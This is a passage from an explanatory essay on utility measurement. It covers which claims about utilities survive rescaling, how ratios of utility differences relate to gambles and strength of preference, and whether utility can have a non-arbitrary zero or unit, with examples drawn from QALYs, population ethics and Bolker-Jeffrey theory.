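The zero-sum test doesn't apply to products, so we have to check geometric means by substitution. Roberts recommends geometric means for combining ratings when each rater uses a ratio scale with a unit of their own. Changing one rater's unit multiplies every option's geometric mean by the same number and leaves the ranking alone. On a utility scale we can also add a constant, which can change the ranking. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities 1 and 9 has a geometric mean of 3, which is below a certain outcome with utility 4. If we add 10 to every utility, the coin flip's geometric mean is √(11 × 19), or about 14.5,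 which is above 14. (Geometric means did give the right ranking on the exponential scale described earlier, but adding a constant is not admissible there.)

In the table below, the agent's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0.

| Claim | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes | The weights are 1 and −1. |
| One gamble has a higher expected utility than another | Yes | Each gamble's probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to 0. |
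| The gain from C to B equals the gain from B to A | Yes | The weights are −1, 2 and −1. The claim is false on every scale. |
| The gain from C to B is 1.5 times the gain from B to A | Yes | In the ratio of differences, b drops out and a cancels. |
| B's standard score among the three outcomes is 0.16 | Yes | The mean shifts with b, and the standard deviation scales with a. |
| Utility is concave in money | Yes | The weights are 1, −t and −(1 − t). |
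| Utility is bounded | Yes | Limits of −M and M become limits of −(aM + \|b\|) and aM + \|b\|. |
| The Arrow-Pratt measure is 0.00001 per dollar | Yes | Differentiating removes b, and dividing removes a. |
| C has utility 0 | No | Adding 1 gives C utility 1. |
| A has positive utility | No | Subtracting 20 gives A utility −10. |
| A has twice the utility of B | No | False of 10 and 6, but true of 8 and 4 after we subtract 2. |
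| A has 10 more units than C | No | Doubling makes the difference 20. |
| A's utility is 25% higher than B's | No | False of 10 and 6, but true of 20 and 16 after we add 10. |
| No outcome has utility above 10 | No | Doubling gives A utility 20. |
| u(A) + u(B) exceeds u(C) | No | 16 exceeds 0, but after we subtract 20 the sum is −24 and C has −20. |
| A sure 4 beats a coin flip between 1 and 9 by geometric mean | No | 4 exceeds 3, but after we add 10 the figures are 14 and about 14.5. |

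### Repairing a claim with reference outcomes

We can often make a failed claim meaningful by naming the reference outcome it left out. If the claim's weights add up to W, we give the reference outcome a weight of −W. For example, "A has twice the utility of B" has weights 1 and −2, so we give the reference outcome C a weight of 1. The result, u(A) − 2u(B) + u(C) = 0, means that the gain from C to A is twice the gain from C to B. Similarly, "A has positive utility" becomes "A is better than C".

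One reference outcome supplies a zero. A claim that also depends on the unit needs two, as we saw with Bangkok's utility of 0.75. Likewise, "B has utility 0.6" becomes meaningful if we replace it with "B lies 60% of the way from C to A":

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = 0.6

Multiplying out gives B, A and C weights of 1, −0.6 and −0.4, which add up to zero. This requires only that the agent prefers A to C, so that the gap between their utilities is positive.

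The repaired claim depends on which reference outcome we choose. One of the replies to Liron points out that going from nothing to chocolate is about 2.67 times (8/3) as good as going from nothing to vanilla. That is true on every scale. But if we start from a cracker with utility 2, the gain from chocolate is 6 times the gain from vanilla. Both claims are correct, but we can't say how many times better chocolate is than vanilla without choosing a starting point.

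Liron's original comparison is incomplete in the same way. Most of the replies assumed that he would get nothing if he didn't get the chocolate, but one assumed that he would get vanilla. With vanilla, the gamble is worth 5.5 on the first scale instead of 4, and he prefers it by a wider margin. If he would get something with utility −10, the gamble is worth −1 and he should take the vanilla.

We can make any claim about utilities invariant by replacing each utility with its position between two reference outcomes, but the resulting claim isn't always useful. Suppose we rank gambles by the geometric mean of these positions. If the reference outcomes have utilities 0 and 10, a coin flip between utilities 1 and 9 scores 0.3 and a certain outcome with utility 4 scores 0.4. If the reference outcomes have utilities −10 and 10, the coin flip scores 0.72 and the certain outcome scores 0.70. Each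 ranking is the same on every utility scale, but the agent prefers the coin flip in both cases, because its expected utility is 5 and the certain outcome's is 4.

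## What does a ratio of utility differences tell us?

A ratio of utility differences has the same value on every scale, and we can translate it into a preference between two gambles. Suppose an agent prefers C to D, and the gain from B to A is k times the gain from D to C:

u(A) − u(B) = k[u(C) − u(D)]

If k is positive, we can move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + k:

(1/(1 + k))·u(A) + (k/(1 + k))·u(D) = (1/(1 + k))·u(B) + (k/(1 + k))·u(C)

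Each side is now the expected utility of a gamble. The agent is therefore indifferent between a gamble that gives A with probability 1/(1 + k) and D otherwise, and one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. The steps also work in reverse, so if she is indifferent between these gambles, the ratio is k.

For example, suppose a person assigns utility 10 to a holiday, 4 to a bicycle, 3 to a radio and 0 to an umbrella. The gain from the bicycle to the holiday is 6 and the gain from the umbrella to the radio is 3, so the ratio of the first gain to the second is k = 2. We draw a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two black ones.

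| Gamble | Red (chance 1/3) | Black (chance 2/3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | Holiday, 10 | Umbrella, 0 | 10/3 |
| B or C | Bicycle, 4 | Radio, 3 | 10/3 |

If she swaps the lower gamble for the upper one, a red ball gets her a holiday instead of a bicycle, and a black ball gets her an umbrella instead of a radio. The loss is twice as likely as the gain, yet she doesn't mind swapping. The ratio is the rate at which she will trade a chance of one change for a chance of the other.

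We can find an unknown ratio by varying the share p of red balls until she is indifferent. The ratio is then (1 − p)/p, which is 2 when a third of the balls are red and 3 when a quarter are.

The Bangkok holiday is a special case, in which the gain from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the gain from Bangkok to Cardiff. Here A and D are both Bangkok, so one gamble gives Bangkok for certain, and the other is the gamble we used to define Bangkok's utility.

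### Does a larger difference mean a stronger preference?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes an outcome's utility as the extent to which it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. This description seems to invite the conclusion that she prefers the holiday to the bicycle twice as strongly as she prefers the radio to the umbrella.

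Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. Her utility therefore rises as much from zero oranges to three as from three to eight. She may want the first three oranges as much as the next five because each extra orange matters less to her, or she may want every orange equally and dislike taking risks. Her preferences over gambles could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

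In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa list as a common fallacy the inference that if u(A) − u(B) is greater than u(C) − u(D), the agent prefers changing from B to A over changing from D to C. This doesn't follow, because the axioms concern her preferences between gambles and don't involve comparisons of changes.

Another fallacy on their list is that an agent prefers one gamble to another *because* it has higher utility. The preference comes first, and we choose the utilities to fit it. They also warned against adjusting expected utility for risk. Suppose four outcomes have utilities 10, 6, 4 and 0. A coin flip between 10 and 0 has the same expected utility as a coin flip between 6 and 4, so the agent is indifferent between them. This holds even if she is cautious and the utilities in the second are less spread out, because her utilities already reflect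 her caution.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg drew a related distinction in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Earlier economists such as Jevons and Marshall thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction, which a person could judge by introspection without considering gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility summarizes choices among gambles. Both notions might give an interval scale, but we construct the two scales from different evidence, so they need not be positive affine transformations of each other, even for the same person.

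### Comparing differences directly

If an agent's preferences between gambles don't determine how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, we could instead start from her comparisons of the differences between outcomes. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet 1955) does this with eleven axioms and no probabilities. Its basic relations are "she does not prefer y to x" and "the difference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w".

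Some of the axioms require these comparisons to be complete and transitive. Another requires differences to add up. If y is between x and z, w is between u and v, and each part of the first interval is no greater than the matching part of the second, then the whole first interval is no greater than the whole second. The axioms also require an outcome halfway between any two others, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. Suppes and Winet proved that an agent who satisfies the axioms has a function whose differences match her comparisons, and that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

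The statement "the first gain is twice the second" is therefore invariant for this function, as it is for a utility function for gambles, so it meets the same test of meaningfulness. With the utility function for gambles, the statement describes her choices among gambles, while with this function it describes her comparisons of gains.

How could we observe these comparisons? Suppes and Winet suggested an experiment with six household appliances of similar price. We give a woman who owns none of them a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, we infer that the gain from toaster to waffle iron is at least as large as the gain from waxer to blender. (Six appliances can only approximate the axioms, since the axioms require a midpoint between any two outcomes.)

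The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out to them that she is really choosing between two pairs, a waffle iron with a waxer and a toaster with a blender. The inference works only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on which others she has. They also suggested asking how much she would pay for each improvement. For this to work, she must be willing to pay more for larger improvements, but the amounts needn't be proportional to the improvements. Dyer and Sarin object that this method brings in a second good, money, and works only if the value of extra money doesn't depend on which outcome she has.

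Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, show how trade-offs can mislead us when this kind of independence fails. They imagine a person who, with income held fixed, values a life by multiplying its quality, which runs from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length. For a life of any given length, value is proportional to quality, so a quality of 0.6 is halfway between these limits in strength of preference.

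Now suppose we ask how many years she would give up for better health. Starting from 50 years, she would give up 40 to raise quality from 0.2 to about 0.447, and the same 40 to raise it from 0.447 to 1. By this measure, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.447. The trade-offs correctly predict which lives she prefers, but they don't measure how strongly she prefers them. An improvement in health is worth more to her when she has longer to enjoy it, so the years she would give up are not a fixed unit of preference strength.

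### One agent with two functions

Dyer and Sarin give an agent two functions. The function u represents her preferences over gambles, and v represents the strength of her preferences between outcomes that are certain. Suppose v(x) = x and u(x) = √x, where x is an amount in dollars.

| Change | Increase in v | Increase in u |
|---|---|---|
| From $0 to $100 | 100 | 10 |
| From $100 to $400 | 300 | 10 |
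| Ratio of the lower gain to the upper | 3 | 1 |

As measured by v, she wants the change from $100 to $400 three times as much as the change from $0 to $100. The two changes are equal gains in u, so she is indifferent between $100 for certain and a coin flip between $400 and nothing. No rescaling of either function can make the two ratios equal.

We can also swap the functions, so that v(x) = √x and u(x) = x. She now wants the two changes equally, but is indifferent between a certain $200 and a coin flip between $400 and nothing. Her Arrow-Pratt measure is zero, so economists would ordinarily call her risk neutral. Dyer and Sarin call her "relatively risk prone", because she accepts fair gambles even though each additional dollar matters less to her.

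They separate the two influences by applying the Arrow-Pratt formula to each function. If r is the result for u and m is the result for v, then

r(x) = m(x) + v′(x)·rᵥ,

where rᵥ is the Arrow-Pratt measure we get when we treat u as a function of v instead of money. The m term reflects how quickly extra money loses value for her, and the remaining term reflects her attitude to risk in that value. When v(x) = x and u(x) = √x, m is zero, so all her risk aversion comes from the remaining term. At $100 it is 0.005 per dollar. When we exchange the functions, the terms are 0.005 and −0.005, and they cancel.

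Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, derive the same split from a thought experiment. They imagine a second good that serves as a yardstick for the value of money. Without risk, the agent ranks combinations of m dollars and y units of this good by f(m) + y, so f(m) is the value of the money in units of the good. Her preferences over gambles for money must also not depend on how much of the good she has.

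These conditions limit how u can differ from f. Suppose she ranks gambles by the expected value of g(f(m) + y). Giving her more of the yardstick adds a constant inside g. Since her preferences over money gambles stay the same, the added constant can change her utilities only by a positive affine transformation. So g must be a straight line or an exponential, up to a choice of zero and unit. Neither agent with a square-root function satisfies this condition when we take v as f. Dyer and Sarin report that Bell and Raiffa also argued that a rational person's attitude to risk in v should be constant, which leads to the same functions.

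The two kinds of ratio can still differ under this restriction. Suppose three outcomes have values v = 0, 1 and 2 in yardstick units, and u = −2⁻ᵛ. Their utilities are −1, −0.5 and −0.25. The gain from the first outcome to the second equals the gain from the second to the third in yardstick units, but is twice as large in utility. An observer who saw only her choices among money gambles could fit them equally well by assuming that g is a straight line and that the value of extra money falls faster.

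### Are choices among gambles the best evidence?

Critics doubt that a separate measure of strength of preference would measure anything. According to Smith and Dyer, these critics object that no choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to the judgment that one improvement is bigger than another. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare two improvements in this way, he would ask what the question meant.

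Dyer replies that people are quite willing to make such comparisons. In an example from Dyer and Smith, a doctor choosing where to work rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. She takes these ratings to mean that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Her willingness to answer doesn't prove that she is measuring anything, but the axioms for differences let us check. If she judges each part of one interval to be smaller than the matching part of another, but the whole to be larger, no function v fits her answers. Suppes and Winet considered introspection a respectable source of evidence in welfare economics, but they preferred to keep their theorem independent of any one way of collecting the comparisons.

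Others accept that preferences have strengths but claim that u already measures them. According to Dyer and Sarin, the economist John Harsanyi, who used these utilities to measure people's welfare, argued that preferences over gambles should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. Suppose she wants to go from no oranges to three exactly as much as she wants to go from three to eight. If she trades three oranges for the coin flip, she has equal chances of a gain and a loss that matter equally to her. On Harsanyi's view, she has no other reason to accept or refuse the trade, so u and v should agree.

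Ellsberg and others replied that axioms about strength of preference don't mention risk, so we can't deduce from them how a person should gamble. Sarin identified the extra assumption needed to connect the two: a person's ranking of improvements in what she gets if a coin lands heads must not depend on what she gets if it lands tails. The axioms of expected utility don't include this assumption. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich 2026) also rejects equating utility with welfare, and treats utility as a hybrid of a person's welfare and her attitude to risk in that welfare.

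A defender of Harsanyi could say that someone who dislikes risk finds losing a gamble worse than just having no oranges. We should then count "no oranges after a lost gamble" as a separate outcome, and u would measure how strongly she wants to avoid it. This may save the claim that u measures strength of preference, but because the outcomes are different, u would no longer measure how much she prefers three oranges to none when no gamble is involved.

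Whether u and v agree in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) derived people's utility for money from their choices among gambles and compared it with their introspective judgments of strength of preference. Analysing such choices with expected utility theory produces inconsistent utilities. In the version published in 2007, Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the utilities became consistent, and agreed with the introspective judgments, when they used prospect theory, which allows people to give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory does.

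This result suggests that choices among gambles can be good evidence of strength of preference, at least for money, if we correct for how people treat probabilities. It doesn't show that such choices are the *only* evidence, since the researchers needed introspective judgments to check whether the two measures agreed. It also doesn't show that u and v must be the same for an agent who obeys the expected-utility axioms.

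### What a ranking says about differences

We can compare the strength of some preferences without using gambles or introspection. In *Ordinal utility differences*, Baccelli (2023) argues that economists are too sweeping when they say, as they often do, that utility differences are meaningless if we know only how an agent ranks the outcomes. If the agent prefers the holiday to the bicycle and the bicycle to the radio, then going from the radio to the holiday is a bigger gain for her than going from the radio to the bicycle. This is true for any assignment of numbers that preserves her ranking.

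A ranking also settles the comparison when one change is an improvement and the other makes things worse, but not when two improvements cover separate parts of the ranking or only partly overlap. Baccelli checks all 24 strict rankings of four outcomes and finds that 8 of them leave the comparison between one fixed pair of changes open. Apart from these gaps, the settled comparisons obey the standard axioms for differences, including the requirement that adjacent differences add up.

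In the urn example, the ranking alone doesn't determine which of two gains is larger. The holiday, bicycle, radio and umbrella had utilities 10, 4, 3 and 0, so the gain from bicycle to holiday was twice the gain from umbrella to radio. If we change the 10 to a 5, the ranking stays the same but the first gain is only a third of the second. Even when a ranking does determine which gain is larger, it doesn't fix their ratio. The gain from umbrella to holiday exceeds the gain from radio to bicycle with both sets of utilities, but it is 10 times as large with the first set and 5 times as large with the second.

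Since u and v both preserve the agent's ranking of sure outcomes, they agree on every comparison of gains that the ranking settles. For instance, x and √x agree that going from $0 to $400 is a bigger gain than going from $100 to $400. But the ranking doesn't settle how the gain from $0 to $100 compares with the gain from $100 to $400, so they can disagree about that.

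## Can utility have a zero or a unit that is not arbitrary?

We can change the zero and unit of an agent's utility function because the new function represents the same preferences over gambles. A transformation is admissible only if it preserves every fact that the numbers represent. If we want the numbers to represent further facts about her, some of these transformations may no longer be admissible, and if we want them to represent fewer facts, others may become admissible.

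Ordinal, interval and ratio scales fit this pattern. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel (2024) traces ordinal scales to a bare ranking, interval scales to preferences among lotteries, and ratio scales to an operation that combines two things into a third.

An extra fact about an agent doesn't always rule out any transformations of her utility function. If her direct comparisons of gains agree with her choices among gambles, every positive affine transformation preserves both. To fix the zero, we need a fact that the function would no longer represent if we added a constant to it.

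### Years of life

Suppose that the utility of a life is the sum of the utilities of its years. Two years at utility 5 are worth 10 and four years at utility 3 are worth 12, so the agent prefers the longer life. If we subtract 2 from the utility of every year, the two lives are worth 6 and 4, and she seems to prefer the shorter one. This takes 4 from the shorter life and 8 from the longer one, but it would take the same amount from two lives of equal length.

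We can use the uniqueness theorem to prove that the zero is fixed. Let u and v be two utility functions for single years, and suppose that adding up either one gives a utility function for gambles whose prizes are whole lives. By the theorem, there are numbers a > 0 and β such that every life's total under v is a times its total under u, plus β. Consider a life that consists of one year of quality x, and another that consists of two such years:

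v(x) = a·u(x) + β

2v(x) = 2a·u(x) + β

Doubling the first equation gives 2v(x) = 2a·u(x) + 2β. So β equals 2β, which means β is 0 and v is a times u.

A year has utility zero if the agent doesn't care whether her life includes it. It is also now meaningful to say that one year is twice as good as another, because this means that she likes one year of the first kind exactly as much as two years of the second. (For the same reason, a constant bonus for every step of a task can change an agent's behaviour if it can prolong the task.)

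The proof requires her to have preferences between lives of different lengths, and the utilities of years to add up. If she cared only about the average year, subtracting 2 from every year would subtract 2 from every life's average, and the zero would be arbitrary again. The zero is still not arbitrary if later years get less weight, because adding a constant to every year still changes a longer life's total by more, as long as every extra year has some weight.

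### Death at 0 and full health at 1

Health economists compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, in *The Zero-Condition*, write the standard model as

U(Q, T) = V(Q)·T,

where T is the number of years a person lives and V(Q) is the value of health state Q. The usual scale gives full health the value 1 and being dead the value 0, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. The model assumes that people are risk neutral about length of life. With health held fixed, a coin flip between 10 and 20 years is as good as 15 years for certain.

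Setting full health at 1 is a convention, because we could set it at 100, multiply every other value by 100 and make the same recommendations. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* extends the model to living standards and redefines 1 as full health with a standard level of consumption. That level could be the national average or the living standard of an average person in a rich country, depending on the decision. The choice changes what the unit stands for, but no experiment could show that one unit is the true one.

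The zero depends on a claim about people's preferences. Adding a constant b to every V(Q) would add bT to the utility of a life, an amount that depends on how long the life lasts. The model therefore fixes the zero at a state whose duration doesn't matter. *Setting Dead at Zero* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2018) examines the case for setting the zero at being dead. The main argument, according to a summary from Radboudumc (2018), a Dutch university hospital, is that only being dead could be a state whose duration doesn't matter.

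The argument doesn't need risk neutrality. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y with time trade-off* uses the more general model L(T)·V(Q), where L can be any utility function for length of life. Smith and Dyer's person, who multiplied quality by the square root of length, fits this model. If someone has no time left to live, it shouldn't matter to her which health state she would have been in, so L(0)·V(Q₁) = L(0)·V(Q₂) for any two health states. If these states differ in value, L(0) must be 0, so immediate death has utility 0.

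There is another way to describe the same lives. Suppose we follow everyone for H years and give each year after death the value d. The total is

V(Q)·T + d(H − T) = (V(Q) − d)·T + dH.

Since dH is the same for everyone, only the difference between V(Q) and d affects the ranking. We could set d at 7 instead of 0 if we also added 7 to the value of every health state. On this description, the number 0 is a convention, and the claim is about how much better or worse each health state is than being dead. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* gives a practical reason to choose 0, which is to avoid adding up an infinite stream of utility from being dead.

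The comparison with being dead affects which treatments we should fund. Suppose one treatment improves ten years of life from 0.5 to 0.7, and another adds three years at 0.5. The gains are 2 and 1.5 QALYs, so the first treatment is better. Now suppose we move the zero from being dead to a terrible state that used to have the value −1, and keep full health at 1. The values 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.75 and 0.85. The first treatment now gains 1, and the second gains 2.25.

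Some health economists think that the usual zero is unnecessary. Schneider (2020) argues that it lacks a sound theoretical basis. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, also object that it gives negative values to states "worse than dead", which they think causes fundamental measurement problems. When treatments change people's health but not how long they live, we don't need a zero because it cancels from every comparison. But to weigh longer lives against healthier ones, we need to know which states are worth prolonging.

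Some preferences don't fit the model. A patient might want one more month in poor health to say goodbye to her family, but find every month after that a burden. If she would always welcome more time in full health, no function L(T) works for both states. We then can't represent each health state by a single value, so we have no reason to expect a single zero.

### The neutral level

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, raises a similar question about whole lives. If we rank populations by their total well-being, adding a positive constant to everyone's well-being favours larger populations. Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that we can't tell whether an extra person would increase the total unless we know whether her well-being is positive or negative. The neutral level is the level of well-being at which adding a person makes the world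 neither better nor worse.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several other zeros for a life. John Broome uses a life that never gets better or worse over time. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson use the value that lives approach as they get arbitrarily short, and Matthew Adler uses the value of never existing. These levels can differ. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, for instance, argue that existing can be better for a person than not existing even if adding her doesn't make the world better. Many philosophers doubt that we can compare a life with non-existence.

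Refusing to choose a zero has strange consequences. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showed that if the ranking of populations must be the same on every interval scale, then, given modest further assumptions, adding a person is an improvement exactly when her life is better than average. If everyone's life were horrible, it would then be good to add people whose lives were slightly less horrible. Nebel finds this implication unacceptable. That is a reason to look for a zero, but we still have to show that a particular level deserves to be called zero.

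### Labels

Calling a level zero doesn't give it any special properties. The Celsius scale assigns 0 to the freezing point of water, but as Nebel notes, this doesn't let us add the temperatures of two objects at 2 degrees and get 4 degrees. When we add 2 and 2 here, we are adding how far each temperature is above freezing.

Giving the status quo utility 0 only makes it a reference outcome, like the ones we used to repair "A has twice the utility of B". The agent's preferences over gambles already determine how far each outcome is from the status quo, and any other outcome could serve as the reference point.

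"Doing nothing" can lead to different outcomes. If a lifeguard stays in his chair, the result could be a quiet afternoon or a drowning. If we set both outcomes at 0, we can't compare his utilities on the two days without first working out how far the zero moved. Setting the zero at the worst outcome has a related problem, because adding a worse one to the list moves the zero. For example, the ICECAP questionnaires, which measure people's capabilities, give 0 to the worst state they can describe. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* notes that this makes it unclear where being dead would be on the scale. So we can't use these scores alone to weigh a better life against a longer one.

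The status quo can be a real zero for people who don't obey the expected-utility axioms. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people evaluate gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is often what they have now. A loss usually matters more to them than a gain of the same size, so their value function has a kink at the reference point. The kink doesn't fix the zero, because adding a constant to the function moves its whole graph up or down without changing where the kink is.

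The zero matters in prospect theory because the weights people give to the probabilities in a gamble with both gains and losses needn't add up to 1. Suppose someone gives the gain in a coin flip a weight of 0.42 and the loss a weight of 0.45. Adding 1 to every value would raise the value of the coin flip by 0.87 and the value of a sure outcome by 1, which could reverse a preference between them. The theory avoids this by giving "no change" from a reference point the value 0. But the reference point can move. Someone who expects a $1,000 bonus may treat a $600 bonus as a loss, so this zero depends on how they think about the decision as well as on the outcomes.

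### Combining lives

Nebel looks for a way to derive a zero of well-being instead of choosing one. He starts with a set of objects, a relation "at least as good as", and an operation that combines any two of the objects into a third. The objects could be episodes of pleasure and pain, with one episode following another. He requires five things:

- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
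- Of any two objects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- When we combine three objects in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbours we join first.
- If A is at least as good as B, it remains so when we put the same object before both or after both, and the converse also holds.
- If A is better than B, enough copies of A and B will make the difference between them outweigh any fixed difference in the other direction.

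These conditions hold if and only if we can assign numbers to the objects so that better objects have higher numbers and U(A combined with B) = U(A) + U(B). These numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, as with the lengths of joined rods.

If adding an object z to any other object B leaves the value unchanged, then U(z) + U(B) = U(B), so U(z) = 0. Unlike the length of a rod, well-being can be negative, since adding an hour of pain can make a life worse.

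The conditions are hard to accept if the objects are segments of a life. The fourth condition implies that the order of the segments doesn't matter, but many people think that a life that steadily improves is better than one that steadily declines, even if their segments are equally good. Nebel also imagines someone who works for years to become an astronaut and succeeds. Her success might be worth less if we replaced those years with equally good years spent on something else. The fifth condition implies that any wonderful life, however long, would be worse than some long enough series of barely worthwhile segments.

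We could instead combine whole lives. If we put them side by side in a population and compare how good the populations are, the conditions amount to ranking populations by total well-being. Someone who also values equality would reject the fourth condition, because adding the same people to two populations can create inequality in only one of them. We could also imagine one person living many lives in succession, but that may be impossible, and a person can think her life is good without wanting to live it repeatedly.

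In his 2024 paper, Nebel assumes that well-being can be measured in this way and studies what follows. To combine two people's lives, he assumes that a single person could have lives exactly as good as each of theirs, which we can then join. He also assumes that adding a period in which someone doesn't exist leaves her well-being unchanged, much as health economists assume that time spent dead adds nothing. He regards it as an open question whether well-being has this structure.

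Even if a measure of well-being has a zero or a unit that is not arbitrary, we may still need a second function to predict choices among gambles, as in Dyer and Sarin's examples. Two agents can agree that one life contains four times as much well-being as another and still differ in how much risk they would take to get the better life.

Combining lives also leaves the unit arbitrary. To fix it, we would need a fact that doubling every utility would disturb. The gap between an agent's best and worst outcomes is not such a fact, because we can describe every other gap as a fraction of it without setting it at 1. (Some researchers have proposed just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect, as a natural unit.)

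### When the agent can't combine outcomes freely

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has preferences over every gamble we can describe, including some that couldn't exist, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such gambles by considering preferences between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the utility of the swim is an average over the ways it might turn out, such as getting cramp or not, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. We can't replace these with probabilities of our choosing.

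With fewer preferences to represent, more transformations are admissible. If U is her utility function and P gives her probabilities, we can replace them with

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d) and P′ = P·(cU + d).

The first formula is a fractional linear transformation. It preserves her ranking if ad − bc is greater than 0. We also need cU + d to be positive for every proposition, so that no probability is zero or negative, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true.

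For example, suppose a student has taken an exam and thinks she has a 1/4 chance of failing, a 1/2 chance of an ordinary pass and a 1/4 chance of a distinction. We apply the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

| News | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She failed | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| She got an ordinary pass | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
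| She got a distinction | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| She didn't get a distinction | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |

Under both descriptions, the last row is the average of the first two, weighted by their probabilities. Under the first description, it is (1/4 × −1 + 1/2 × 0) divided by 3/4, which is −1/3. Under the second, it is (1/8 × −2 + 1/2 × 0) divided by 5/8, which is −2/5. Her ranking of the news is also the same under both.

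However, the ratio of utility differences has changed. The gain from failing to passing used to equal the gain from passing to a distinction, and it is now three times as large. An agent's preferences over all gambles would determine this ratio, but the student's preferences don't, because here we can't offer her a gamble with whatever probabilities we like.

The cross-ratio, which compares two ratios of differences, does survive. For propositions w, x, y and z with different utilities, it is

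[(U(w) − U(y)) / (U(w) − U(z))] ÷ [(U(x) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(z))].

Let w be a distinction, x an ordinary pass, y no distinction and z failing. In the original utilities, the two ratios are 2/3 and 1/3. In the new ones they are 2/5 and 1/5. The cross-ratio is 2 in both cases. This works because the transformation turns each difference U(x) − U(y) into

(ad − bc)·(U(x) − U(y)) / [(cU(x) + d)·(cU(y) + d)].

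The cross-ratio is the product of two differences divided by the product of two others. Each proposition appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all the extra factors cancel.

If her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, they are again unique up to a positive affine transformation. A positive c would make cU + d negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative c would make it negative for a sufficiently good one, so c must be 0. The condition on propositions that are certain then makes d equal to 1, which leaves U′ = aU + b and P′ = P. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the same division geometrically: probabilities are unique when the only mixtures of P and P·U that are positive for every proposition are multiples of P.

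It is hard to say what an agent with such utilities would be like. Broome observes that she can't have a best or a worst proposition, but some agents with bounded utilities don't have one either. Whether utility is bounded on just one side isn't a meaningful question in this theory. Suppose her utilities come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and a proposition that is certain to be true has utility 0. Replacing U by U/(1 − U) turns 0.9 into 9 and 0.99 into 99, so the new utilities have no upper bound.

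We can also restore uniqueness by representing more facts. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions adding judgments about which propositions are more probable. If the student considers failing and getting a distinction equally likely, we have to reject the new probabilities of 1/8 and 3/8, because the two probabilities are equal only if c is 0.

### Utilities that depend on the state of the world

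Another source of freedom is that an outcome may be worth more to an agent in some circumstances than in others. Suppose a woman must decide whether to sell umbrellas or ice cream tomorrow. We know her preferences over all such choices, but not how likely she thinks rain is or how much she would value her earnings in each kind of weather. Both of the following descriptions fit her preferences.

| | Chance of rain | Umbrellas, rain | Umbrellas, sun | Ice cream, rain | Ice cream, sun |
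|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Second description | 1/4 | 16 | 4/3 | 0 | 4 |

We get from the first description to the second by halving the probability of rain and doubling every utility in the rain. The probability of sun rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so we multiply every utility in the sun by 2/3. Probability times utility stays the same in each kind of weather, so selling umbrellas still has an expected utility of 5 and selling ice cream 3. The expected utility of anything else she could sell would also stay the same.

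Ratios of utility differences are meaningful within each kind of weather but not between them. In the first description, the advantage of umbrellas in the rain is 8 and the advantage of ice cream in the sun is 4. In the second, these advantages are 16 and 8/3, so the ratio rises from 2 to 6. We can also move the zero in the rain without moving it in the sun, because adding 10 to every utility in the rain adds the same amount to the expected utility of every choice.

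In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine a single probability for each event. But as *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains, this uniqueness depends on an implicit assumption that the same thing gives the agent the same utility whatever happens, so we have to decide what counts as the same thing. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if it rains and three dollars if it is sunny, and that a woman who values bets by their expected winnings is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it is sunny. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility in both kinds of weather, her probability of rain is 1/2. If we assume this about a euro instead, it is 1/4.

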